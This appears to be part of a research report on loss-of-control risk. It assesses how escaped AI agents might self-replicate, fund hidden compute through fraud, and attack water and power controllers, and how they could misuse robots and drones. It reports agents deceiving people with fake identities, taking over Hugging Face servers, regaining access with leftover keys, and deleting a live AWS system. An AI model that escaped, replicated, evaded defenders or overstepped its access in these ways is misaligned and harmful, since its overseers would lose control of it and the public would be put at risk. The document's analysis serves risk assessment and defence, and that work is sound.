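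The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. Each score is the probability of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of attempts would score about 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). In a real escape, a failed attempt may alert somebody, so having ten attempts would help less than it does in a test.

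The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves and copy weights past simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run on new customers, and with setting up copies that would keep running after something broke. By December 2025 the institute reported that two newer models had passed 60% on its replication tests, but it still thought a real attempt would probably fail.

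*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test at Palisade Research that combines several stages. An agent had to break into a vulnerable computer on a network, install a model there and start it with the agent's own instructions and tools.

| Model acting as the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
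| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved from 6% to 81% in under a year. But the model that reached 81%, Claude Opus 4.6, could not copy itself because Anthropic keeps its weights private. Instead, it installed Qwen, a weaker model from Alibaba whose weights are public, on the other computer. The two Qwen models copied themselves, which is replication in the full sense.

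A successful copy can then attack another computer. Whether the number of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes on average, as in an epidemic. With a 33% success rate, a copy that makes three attempts leaves 0.99 successors on average, and the population slowly dies out. With four attempts it leaves 1.32, and the population grows. With an 81% success rate, two attempts are enough for growth. This assumes that each copy keeps finding computers that are both vulnerable and equipped with a suitable chip. The researchers' network supplied such computers, but they are much rarer on the open internet, where owners also sometimes check what is running on their machines.

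The 2026 incidents add some evidence for each stage:

| Stage | What agents have managed | What remains undemonstrated or still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Money and identity | Deceived real people with fake identities | Passing strict identity checks reliably; earning a steady income |
| Compute | Rented cloud computers in tests; took over servers at Hugging Face | Keeping seized servers once the owner responds |
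| Copying weights | Copied public weights to new machines in Palisade's test | Copying a leading developer's own weights out of its systems |
| Persistence | Regained control at OpenAI with keys that earlier agents had left | Running for months through repairs, price changes and attempts at removal |

Identity checks may be a weaker barrier than they were in 2025, since agents now deceive people without being asked to. But in July, Hugging Face's ordinary checks rejected some of OpenAI's agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The evidence is weakest for persistence. The agents at Hugging Face had access for about two days, and none of the tests required a copy to survive for months while people tried to remove it.

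### The cost of running copies

An escaped model would have to pay for its hardware or steal it. The basic calculation is simple:

yearly upkeep = chips per copy × hourly price per chip × 8,760 hours × number of copies

The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model depends mainly on memory. Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller model in Palisade's test, ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte just to store them. Nvidia's newer B200 chip holds a little under 200 gigabytes, so six might just fit the weights, and a standard server with eight leaves room for the agent's working text. Rental prices vary a lot between providers and from month to month, so this section assumes round figures for ordinary cloud rental of $1.50 an hour for the A100 and $5 an hour for each B200.

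The small copy then costs $36 a day and the large one $960. But a large server can hold the weights once and process many agents' text at the same time, which is how AI companies serve their customers cheaply. If 50 agents share a server, each costs about $19 a day.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost per agent | Yearly cost of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one A100 each | $13,140 | $13.1 million |
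| Large model, eight B200s each | $350,400 | $350.4 million |
| Large model, 50 agents sharing eight B200s | $7,008 | $7.0 million |

To cover the rent, the small agent has to earn $1.50 an hour around the clock, and each agent on a shared server has to earn 80 cents an hour. Those are tiny amounts for anything that can do useful office work. Six newer models failed to recover a £350 train refund in the experiment described earlier, but an agent that had succeeded and kept the money could have run a small copy for nearly 13 days.

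An escaped AI would find it harder to earn a steady margin than the low hourly figures suggest. Anyone can rent the same chips and run a public model lawfully, without hiding its identity or laundering its income. If a lawfully run model can do a job for a dollar an hour, customers have little reason to pay an escaped one two dollars. Competition should push the price of such work towards the cost of compute, so crime is the more likely source of profit.

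The agents in the Hugging Face breach didn't have to pay for computing, because OpenAI paid for their chips. According to METR's account, its investigators used about $400,000 of credits in six working days on agents that analysed what the other agents had done, which gives an idea of what this kind of work costs at customer prices.

An agent could avoid rent by taking over other people's machines. But at the prices above, the owner of a hijacked eight-chip server would lose $960 a day in rental income, and so would have a good reason to find out why it is busy.

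### METR's rogue replication threat model

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how these pieces could combine. In this scenario, model weights are stolen from large developers or published. Agents running on them earn money, perhaps through fraud, and buy more compute. They spread across hidden groups of machines so that the authorities cannot shut them all down, and eventually become numerous enough to do serious harm. METR saw no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers.

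Email fraud is a useful test of those numbers, since an agent can do it from anywhere. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a manager and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. Victims reported about $2.8 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2024. If rogue agents took 5% of that, they would have $140 million a year, enough to pay for about 10,700 small copies, or for 400 large servers shared by 20,000 agents.

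METR's range is in human workers, and an agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40. If agents were as productive per hour as people, 20,000 of them would do the work of about 84,000 people. The lower end of METR's range therefore passes the test easily. A lack of money would not stop a capable rogue population from reaching the thousands, and the population could reach the tens of thousands without dominating even one type of crime.

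Doing the work of a million workers would take about 238,000 agents. Running them on shared servers would cost about $1.7 billion a year, equal to 60% of the losses from email fraud reported to the FBI. Running them as small copies would cost $3.1 billion, more than all of those losses. The agents would also have to keep finding enough victims after banks and companies noticed the increase in fraud and tightened their checks. Growth on that scale seems to require either several large criminal markets at once or agents good enough to earn billions from lawful customers who don't know what they are hiring.

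It would also leave a large physical trace. The shared arrangement needs 38,000 advanced chips in almost 4,800 servers. Each server draws around 14 kilowatts, for a total of close to 70 megawatts. Hiding that much equipment means dividing it among many landlords and cloud accounts, and each account adds an identity check to pass and a bill to pay on time. Money would probably support a larger population than could stay hidden, though nobody has measured how large a hidden population could get.

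These limits depend heavily on the model. If a future small model could do what large ones do now, the yearly cost per agent would fall again and the hardware would be easier to hide. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, compressed to half a byte per number, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, and millions of those cards are in private homes.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects faster progress than METR's scenario requires. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK reports that cybersecurity experts have questioned his warning because the internet consists of many separate systems and such a botnet would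 need large resources.

The critics are right that most of the cameras, routers and office computers a botnet might hijack could never run a large model. Their case against the botnet itself is less clear, because simple programs on a million hijacked machines could take instructions from a few hundred servers that do run the model. The botnet would depend on those servers, so defenders who found them could cut off its source of new instructions without having to clean the hijacked devices.

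## Reaching power grids, water works and other infrastructure

An AI agent on a rented or hijacked server can send email and move money, but it can't cut off a city's water unless it can get a command to a pump. It can gain that access by breaking through the owner's defences, or the owner can grant it by connecting the agent to the equipment. An agent that breaks in has to find a way through, and it loses its access if defenders notice and remove it. An agent that was granted access already has valid permissions, and staff expect to see it on the system.

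### From the office network to the pump

Suppose the manager of a waterworks expects high demand and changes the pumping schedule on an office computer. In the control room, which has its own network, an operator sees the new schedule and raises the target level for a tank. A programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer near the pump, compares that target with a sensor reading and switches on the motor. It keeps reading the sensor and correcting the pump many times a second, whether or not anybody is watching. NIST, the American standards institute, classes such industrial control systems as operational technology, along with building automation and transport systems.

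Engineers sort these computers into levels, from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies list established and potential uses of AI at each level in their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Level | At a waterworks | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
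| Business networks | Email, billing, schedules | Language models and agents that improve office work; analysis of plant data |
| Site-wide supervision | Records of flow and pressure, maintenance plans | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance; advice to operators |
| Local supervision | Control-room screens | Spotting early signs of a fault and alerting operators |
| Controllers | The computer that switches the pump | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep to a known safe state |
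| Field devices | Pumps, valves, sensors | Supplying data for the other levels |

Infrastructure operators typically use language models at the business level, sometimes on data that staff have exported from the control network. The models nearer the machinery are mostly small predictive ones, which can detect a worn bearing but can't plan how to break into a network. The AI systems that might resist shutdown or escape are therefore mostly the ones furthest from the machinery.

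### What stands between an agent and the machinery

Many operators put a firewall between the office and control networks. Some use a one-way link that sends data out and physically can't carry anything back, and some plants have no connection between the two. Separation slows an intruder, but people still carry files and laptops between the networks. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably entered the plant on a USB stick.

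Mechanical safeguards don't depend on the network. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure passes a limit, and no command can change the stiffness of the spring. But each device guards against one danger that an engineer foresaw, so a relief valve that can prevent a burst tank does nothing about an agent that turns the pumps off.

Electricity grids rely on protective relays, which measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the readings are abnormal. In August 2003, relays disconnected lines and power stations across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. Because the relays had protected the equipment, most customers had power again within two days. Many modern relays are networked computers, which gives an intruder a reason to target them.

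Staff can also run a lot of equipment by hand, but this helps more with recovery than with prevention. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices in which automated systems acted faster than their operators could intervene. Manual operation also takes practice, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it.

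Differences between sites are another obstacle. The same pump command may be a named variable on one controller and a numbered memory location on another, so an attack that works at one plant may do nothing at the next. Human attackers have often spent months studying a single target.

### Simulated attacks on offices and controllers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

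Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. At first no model could finish it. Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported, so their failures were little evidence of how they would handle the control system itself. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

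These test networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each step carried a 10% chance of an alarm that led somebody to cut the agent off. Even an agent that never made a mistake would get through seven steps only 48% of the time, and 32 steps only 3% of the time. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders because the simpler settings have become too easy for AI.

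In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as Sol's 51%. If evasion in these tasks resembles hiding from a real security team, the models have improved least at avoiding detection, which is the skill an intruder needs most on a monitored system.

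*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents could do once connected to a controller. The test used four commercial controllers wired to four simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. Agents running on five models received a network route to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful state to bring about, such as overheating. They did not know how the controller was programmed or which of its values mattered. To succeed, an agent had to hold the harmful state for 30 seconds.

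| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed a value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Pushed the process into an abnormal state | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most of the early failures involved two of the four controllers, which only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash managed to read. Differences between sites were thus a serious obstacle for the weaker models, but much less of one for the strongest. Of the 240 runs, 48 used GPT-5.5, and it succeeded in 38 of those (79%), even though nobody had studied the target for it in advance.

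The later failures came from the process itself. In one simulated plant, an agent had to hold the temperature above 130°C, but an automatic trip forced cooling if it rose above 135°C. Agents succeeded in 20 of the 36 runs in which they had changed a relevant value, although the experiment doesn't establish that the temperature stayed below the trip point throughout those runs. When Zhou and colleagues let agents see more of the process in a matched set of runs, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%.

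These tanks were simulated, and an overheated tank would not necessarily break within 30 seconds. The experiment also had no operator who might notice the temperature and cut the power. Zhou and colleagues recommend safety mechanisms that don't depend on values an intruder can rewrite, and a relief valve is one example. Their results are good evidence that a capable agent with a connection to a process can take control of it, but they provide little evidence about how often an agent would get that connection or how much it would destroy.

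The closest real case had a human attacker in charge. In January 2026 the attacker broke into the office network of the utility that provides water and drainage for the Monterrey area in Mexico, with Anthropic's Claude doing most of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the control network, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network, and says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

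The utility's ordinary defences therefore stopped the attack at the login page, after it had already succeeded in the office. A better model might have found another way in. But the attack failed at the boundary that PLCBench leaves out, so the 79% is not a success rate against real waterworks.

### Access that operators grant

No public register lists the AI systems that control physical equipment, but a few cases are well known. Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every few minutes the system chooses new settings, a local control system checks them against fixed limits, and operators can take over at any time. In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, Alibaba's City Brain has adjusted traffic lights in response to the flow of cars. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and wind output. Conventional software makes the second-by-second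 adjustments, and human dispatchers make the larger decisions.

The AI systems used in infrastructure are mostly specialised for one job. A system that sets fan speeds cannot plan how to avoid being switched off, though a bad setting could still do damage. General-purpose agents have gained authority faster in cloud computing, where they manage other computers and a single command can delete a service.

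A much-discussed example is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to the report, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon rejected the story in a public statement, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Storage, databases and computing kept working.

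The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. GeekWire points out that the Financial Times's original story already included Amazon's user-error defence. Amazon's statement calls the interruption brief without giving a duration, and it doesn't deny that an AI tool was involved. Amazon told the press that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The accounts differ more on a second incident. Amazon's public statement calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder reports that Amazon told the press the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if something went wrong internally.

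Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. But the permissions alone don't explain the deletion, because by the Financial Times's account an agent used them and chose a drastic way to finish its task. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution against rash actions by both engineers and agents.

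The Kiro outage is weak evidence about unstoppable AI, because Kiro did not resist anyone and the damage was small. An AWS outage two months earlier took down far more, and Amazon traced it to a bug in ordinary automation software, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* recalls. The Kiro outage is better evidence about how an agent can end up with too much access. An engineer had broader permissions than anyone intended, the agent worked with those permissions, and Amazon tightened its rules afterwards. A water company that connected an agent to its pumps could make the same mistake.

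### What past attacks and failures cost

People have attacked or accidentally disabled infrastructure often enough to show how much damage software can do.

| Event | Affected | Time to restore | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months | No reliable public figure |
| Blackout in western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | No official figure; roughly $0.7 million in lost supply |
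| Blackout in Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity demand | Just over an hour | No official figure |
| CrowdStrike update, worldwide, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to about 10 days | About $5.4 billion for large US companies |

Stuxnet is the clearest case of software breaking machines. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they failed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The Iranian operators lost control at the sensing stage, because their screens showed normal readings while the machines were failing. Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers but did almost nothing on most of them, because it targeted one plant's equipment.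 Iran replaced the centrifuges within months.

In 2015 attackers spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors before opening breakers at about 30 substations. Crews restored power by driving out and closing the breakers by hand, although the distributors had to run without full remote control for months afterwards. The $730,000 cost in the table is a rough estimate. The attack left about 73 megawatt-hours undelivered, and economists often value lost supply at around $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The estimate excludes repairs to the control systems.

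The 2016 attackers used a program that could operate the breakers automatically, and they may have wanted to do much more than cut power for an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would be damaged when crews hurried to restore power. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, the attackers understood that a long blackout depends on broken equipment, but they could not cause one even after long preparation.

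The CrowdStrike outage happened without an attacker. The security company sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, about 7,000 times the estimated value of the electricity that Ukraine lost in 2015.

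This comparison suggests that an AI could do wide damage more easily through access it had been given than by breaking in. CrowdStrike's customers had given its software deep permissions on millions of similar machines, so one mistake reached all of them within minutes, whereas the attackers in Ukraine had to work on each distributor separately. An AI agent that maintained software for thousands of utilities would have access like CrowdStrike's. However, most of the machines that crashed in 2024 were office computers and servers, and a pump controller with its own program would have kept running.

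### From hours to months

If an attacker uses a computer to open a breaker, workers can close it again by hand. To keep a region without power for months, an attacker would have to break so much slow-to-replace equipment that utilities ran out of spares and crews.

Large power transformers are the usual example of grid equipment that is slow to replace. They weigh up to about 400 tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 an advisory council to the US president cited waiting times of about one and a half to four years. Utilities keep some spares and can borrow others. Losing one transformer, or one substation, rarely causes a long blackout because operators can reroute power. When gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013, the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and finished repairs in 27 days.

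Software could do similar damage in principle. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands. But relays, temperature trips and cooling systems protect transformers, and an attacker would have to defeat enough of these safeguards at each site to cause damage. No known cyberattack has destroyed large transformers across a grid.

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimates what a successful attack might cost. In its scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. The economic loss is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. The study assumes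 that the attack works, so it can't show how likely the attack is.

AI could change that likelihood by preparing attacks on many sites at once. A human team that needs months for each power station can't easily prepare 50, while copies of an agent could study all of them in parallel. Wrecking 50 generators would still take about 500 attempts if one in ten succeeded, and 5,000 if one in a hundred did, which is more than the number of large generators in the region. The attempts would have to come close together, because the first wrecked generator would put every other operator on guard.

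More alarmingly, a widely reported 2014 analysis by the US energy regulator found that losing nine key substations on a hot day could black out most of the country. An internal memo suggested that recovery could take 18 months if a transformer factory were lost too. Those figures are based on somebody physically destroying the substations. They also don't show how much of the grid engineers could restart in separate sections, which would restore power to some people sooner.

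Estimates of deaths vary even more. A 2011 study for the German parliament concluded that a two-week blackout across several states would bring the country close to social collapse, as water, food and medical supplies failed within days. At a congressional hearing in 2008, the chairman of a US commission on electromagnetic attack accepted a congressman's figure, taken from a novel, that a lasting loss of infrastructure might leave only a tenth of Americans alive. The figure was not based on a model, and the chairman added that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people.

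Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated the lost service at 3.4 billion customer-hours, at least 2,500 times the loss in the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath caused 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, about one resident in 1,100. Ships and aircraft brought fuel, generators and repair crews from the US mainland, which still had electricity. A country that lost its whole grid would have to get that help from abroad.

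## Acting through robots, drones and hired people

The routes described so far rely on fixed equipment, such as circuit breakers, which can't carry a parcel, mend a cable or keep repair crews out of a substation. An AI system has no body to do these things, as sceptics point out, but it could direct mobile machines or people to do them, much as a general can have a bridge destroyed without leaving headquarters. The strength of the sceptics' objection therefore depends on which machines and people would carry out the system's instructions, how well they would do it, and for how long.

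### Machines an agent could use

| Machine | Number | What it does unaided | Running time | Who can update or halt all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in operation in 2025 | Repeats programmed movements in one spot | Continuous, on mains power | Nobody; each factory controls its own |
| Humanoid robots | About 38,000 from January 2025 to June 2026, by one count | Walks, performs rehearsed routines, handles simple objects | About 2 hours for a common model | The maker, for robots that are online |
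| Driverless taxis | About 3,000 at Waymo, the largest US operator, in December 2025 | Drives in mapped cities, with remote staff on call | Under 400 km per charge | The operator |
| Civilian drones | More than 800,000 on the US register | Flies a set route and returns | 25 to 45 minutes for a typical camera drone | The maker, if owners install its updates |

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. China has around 2 million, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, so an agent that broke into a car plant could ruin the cars or injure somebody inside the safety fence, but it could not move the robots anywhere else. Factories also buy from competing makers and program their robots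 for particular products, so an intruder would have to start again at each plant.

Mobile robots are less common, but one owner sometimes has a large fleet of them. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. A single compromised system might give access to many robots in a fleet like that, but robots built to carry shelves across a flat warehouse floor would not work well outdoors.

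Counts of humanoid robots vary because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A rival firm counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body that counted more than 40,000 from China alone. One point of dispute is whether robots on wheels count as humanoids. The Chinese maker Unitree argues that they don't, while its competitor Agibot sells both wheeled and legged robots.

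The table adds Counterpoint's half-year figure to the 16,000 installations it counted for 2025, as reported in Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. That makes about one recent humanoid for every 130 industrial robots. Few of them do factory work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) cites Counterpoint's estimate that 33.6% are for entertainment, 27% for research and producing training data, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. The rival firm puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two firms' figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes uses such as greeting shoppers.

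Humanoid robots have quickly become better at moving. In 2026 one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. The best robot time a year earlier was over two and a half hours. But Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that the robot had a mapped track, its own lane and a support crew. Unitree's G1, a common model, runs for about two hours per charge, and its arms lift only two or three kilograms. The Chinese company UBTech makes a humanoid that can swap its own battery, so it can keep working as long as the charging station has power.

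Driverless taxis are larger and faster, and their operators can update the whole fleet at once. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had passed stopped school buses, and it fixed the software with a remote update. Later that month a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. The cars sent so many requests for confirmation that Waymo's remote staff fell behind, and many cars stopped in the road until the company suspended the service. A fleet that depends on remote staff and working networks would be a poor tool for an agent during the kind of disaster it might cause.

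Ordinary cars are a bigger concern. In 2023, Tesla used a remote update to change the driver-assistance software in about two million American cars as part of one recall. Of the machines considered here, cars like these could probably do the most damage in a day, because they already travel at speed among people. An intruder would first have to get a harmful update past the manufacturer's digital signature checks, and then avoid detection in the small group of cars that usually receives updates first. Owners could also stop driving once crashes began.

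### How well AI models control robots

In October 2025, general-purpose language models were still poor at controlling robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested them on household delivery tasks. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and understanding social situations.

By late 2026 the best general-purpose agents were much better at controlling robots. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) gave unmodified agents an on-screen workspace for controlling a robot. The agent places a virtual gripper over the camera image, checks its position, and then sends the real gripper there. It looks at the result and repeats these steps until the task is done. Running on GPT-6 Astra, the agent succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with a real wheeled robot. The tasks were switching on a lamp by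 its chain, putting a toy in a drawer, folding a towel, wiping a table and opening a basket. It failed once, when it grabbed the lamp's stem instead of the chain.

In the same experiment, the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 73% of runs on six simulated tasks, and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in 38%. Astra succeeded in all of them, and in 93% even without the special workspace. The researchers gave none of these models robot-specific training, so developers who improve a general model may also improve its control of robots without trying to. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports similar results on real robots, where agents that write and revise programs as they work succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups.

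*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual actions rather than final scores in Astra's runs on 12 sets of robot tasks. About half of the successful runs included at least one failed action that the agent recovered from. Runs without a failed action succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for runs with one or two. Astra almost never reached for the wrong object, but it struggled with precision. Three in five grasping failures happened as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. In nearly a tenth of the grasping failures, the agent kept lifting or carrying after it had lost the object.

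Astra recovered from 58% of its failed actions overall but from only about a third of its physical alignment failures, which are common in jobs like fitting a connector into a socket. An agent replacing a server's power supply would have to do a lot of such work. These figures call for some caution because Astra also graded the actions. Its judgments of whether an action had succeeded matched human labels for 79% of a 400-action sample, and agreement passed 90% after the annotators rechecked the disputed cases.

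Models built specially for robots react faster but perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. In *X2Real* (2026), one such model's success rate in simulation fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several such models on tasks that require common sense. None had a success rate above 30% on any task, and success rates dropped below 20% when the object was covered or partly hidden.

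Engineers can therefore choose between a slow controller with good judgement and a quick one with poor judgement. Hu and colleagues allowed their agents an hour for most simulated tasks, although most successful runs took far less, and they say the method is unsuitable for tasks such as catching a ball. A person could walk up to a robot that pauses to compute between movements and switch it off. Long jobs are also harder than single tasks. An agent with a 96% success rate per task would complete 20 tasks in a row only 44% of the time, unless it noticed and repaired its failures. Slowness is the limit most likely to disappear soon, because developers have strong commercial reasons to make models faster.

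### Getting robots to do dangerous things

A robot's own language model might refuse a harmful order, but *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science Robotics*, argues that such refusals give too little protection. It cites experiments in which people used text alone to lead robots into dangerous behaviour, although the robots had rejected openly malicious commands. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a case from these experiments in which a model agreed to deliver an explosive device. Barez, a co-author of *Beyond alignment*, writes that a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to leave one.

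The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Barez calls the tests recent, but GRASP Lab attributes them to earlier research that the paper cites. People gave the orders in the tests, so the results are not evidence that a model would decide to hurt anyone. The tests are relevant because an escaped agent could also send orders, and the robot's model might not be able to tell that a machine had written them.

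Robey and colleagues recommend safety checks at several stages between an instruction and the robot's movement. Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake, and zones around people that the robots' arms cannot enter. If the brake doesn't depend on the model's judgement, no message can disable it, as with the relief valve in a waterworks.

### Weapons without a recall link

Some armed drones can't be called back after launch, because their designers expected to lose contact with them. A pilot normally steers a drone by radio, using video it sends back from its camera, and a jammer drowns both signals in noise. Jamming became so heavy along the front in Ukraine that many drones lost contact just before they reached their targets.

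Designers responded by having the drone do parts of the pilot's job. A drone with a tracking camera can finish its approach to a target the pilot has already selected. It can also find its way without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. Some weapons search for a type of target themselves. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such autonomy could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Jamming can still block a genuine recall order, although encryption can stop an enemy from faking one.

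Besides autonomy, both sides in Ukraine counter jamming with drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot can still turn the drone round, but the fibre's length usually limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometres at most.

In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a small drone that explodes on its target, and that such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. This is the best-known early report of weapons with that ability, but the panel did not establish whether any had attacked in that mode or whether anybody had died. Simpler weapons without a link are now routine. The basic version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia uses in large numbers, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 Russian drones and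 decoys in one night in September 2025.

Fuel and explosives put firm limits on all of these. A Kargu-2 can fly for about half an hour and carries little more than a kilogram of explosive. By common estimates, a Shahed flies up to 2,000 kilometres at around 180 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for about 11 hours. If somebody launched 1,000 Shaheds with 50 kilograms of explosive each, nobody could recall them and they could kill many people, but all of them would be gone by the next morning. Together they would have delivered 50 tonnes of explosive, with about a three-hundredth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A longer campaign needs people or machines to build, fuel, arm and launch more drones, and defenders can attack the factories and launch sites. Landmines last much longer because they need no fuel to wait. A drone can stretch its battery by landing and waiting with its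 motors off, but the battery still runs out eventually.

An AI system also couldn't redirect a drone that flies without a communications link, so it would have to corrupt the targeting software or the mission plan before launch. Ukraine's government says the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. If a large share of a stockpile that size used the same targeting software, one bad update could affect all of those drones still in storage. Soldiers would still have to fit the batteries and warheads and carry the drones outside, and they would probably stop after the first few attacked their own side.

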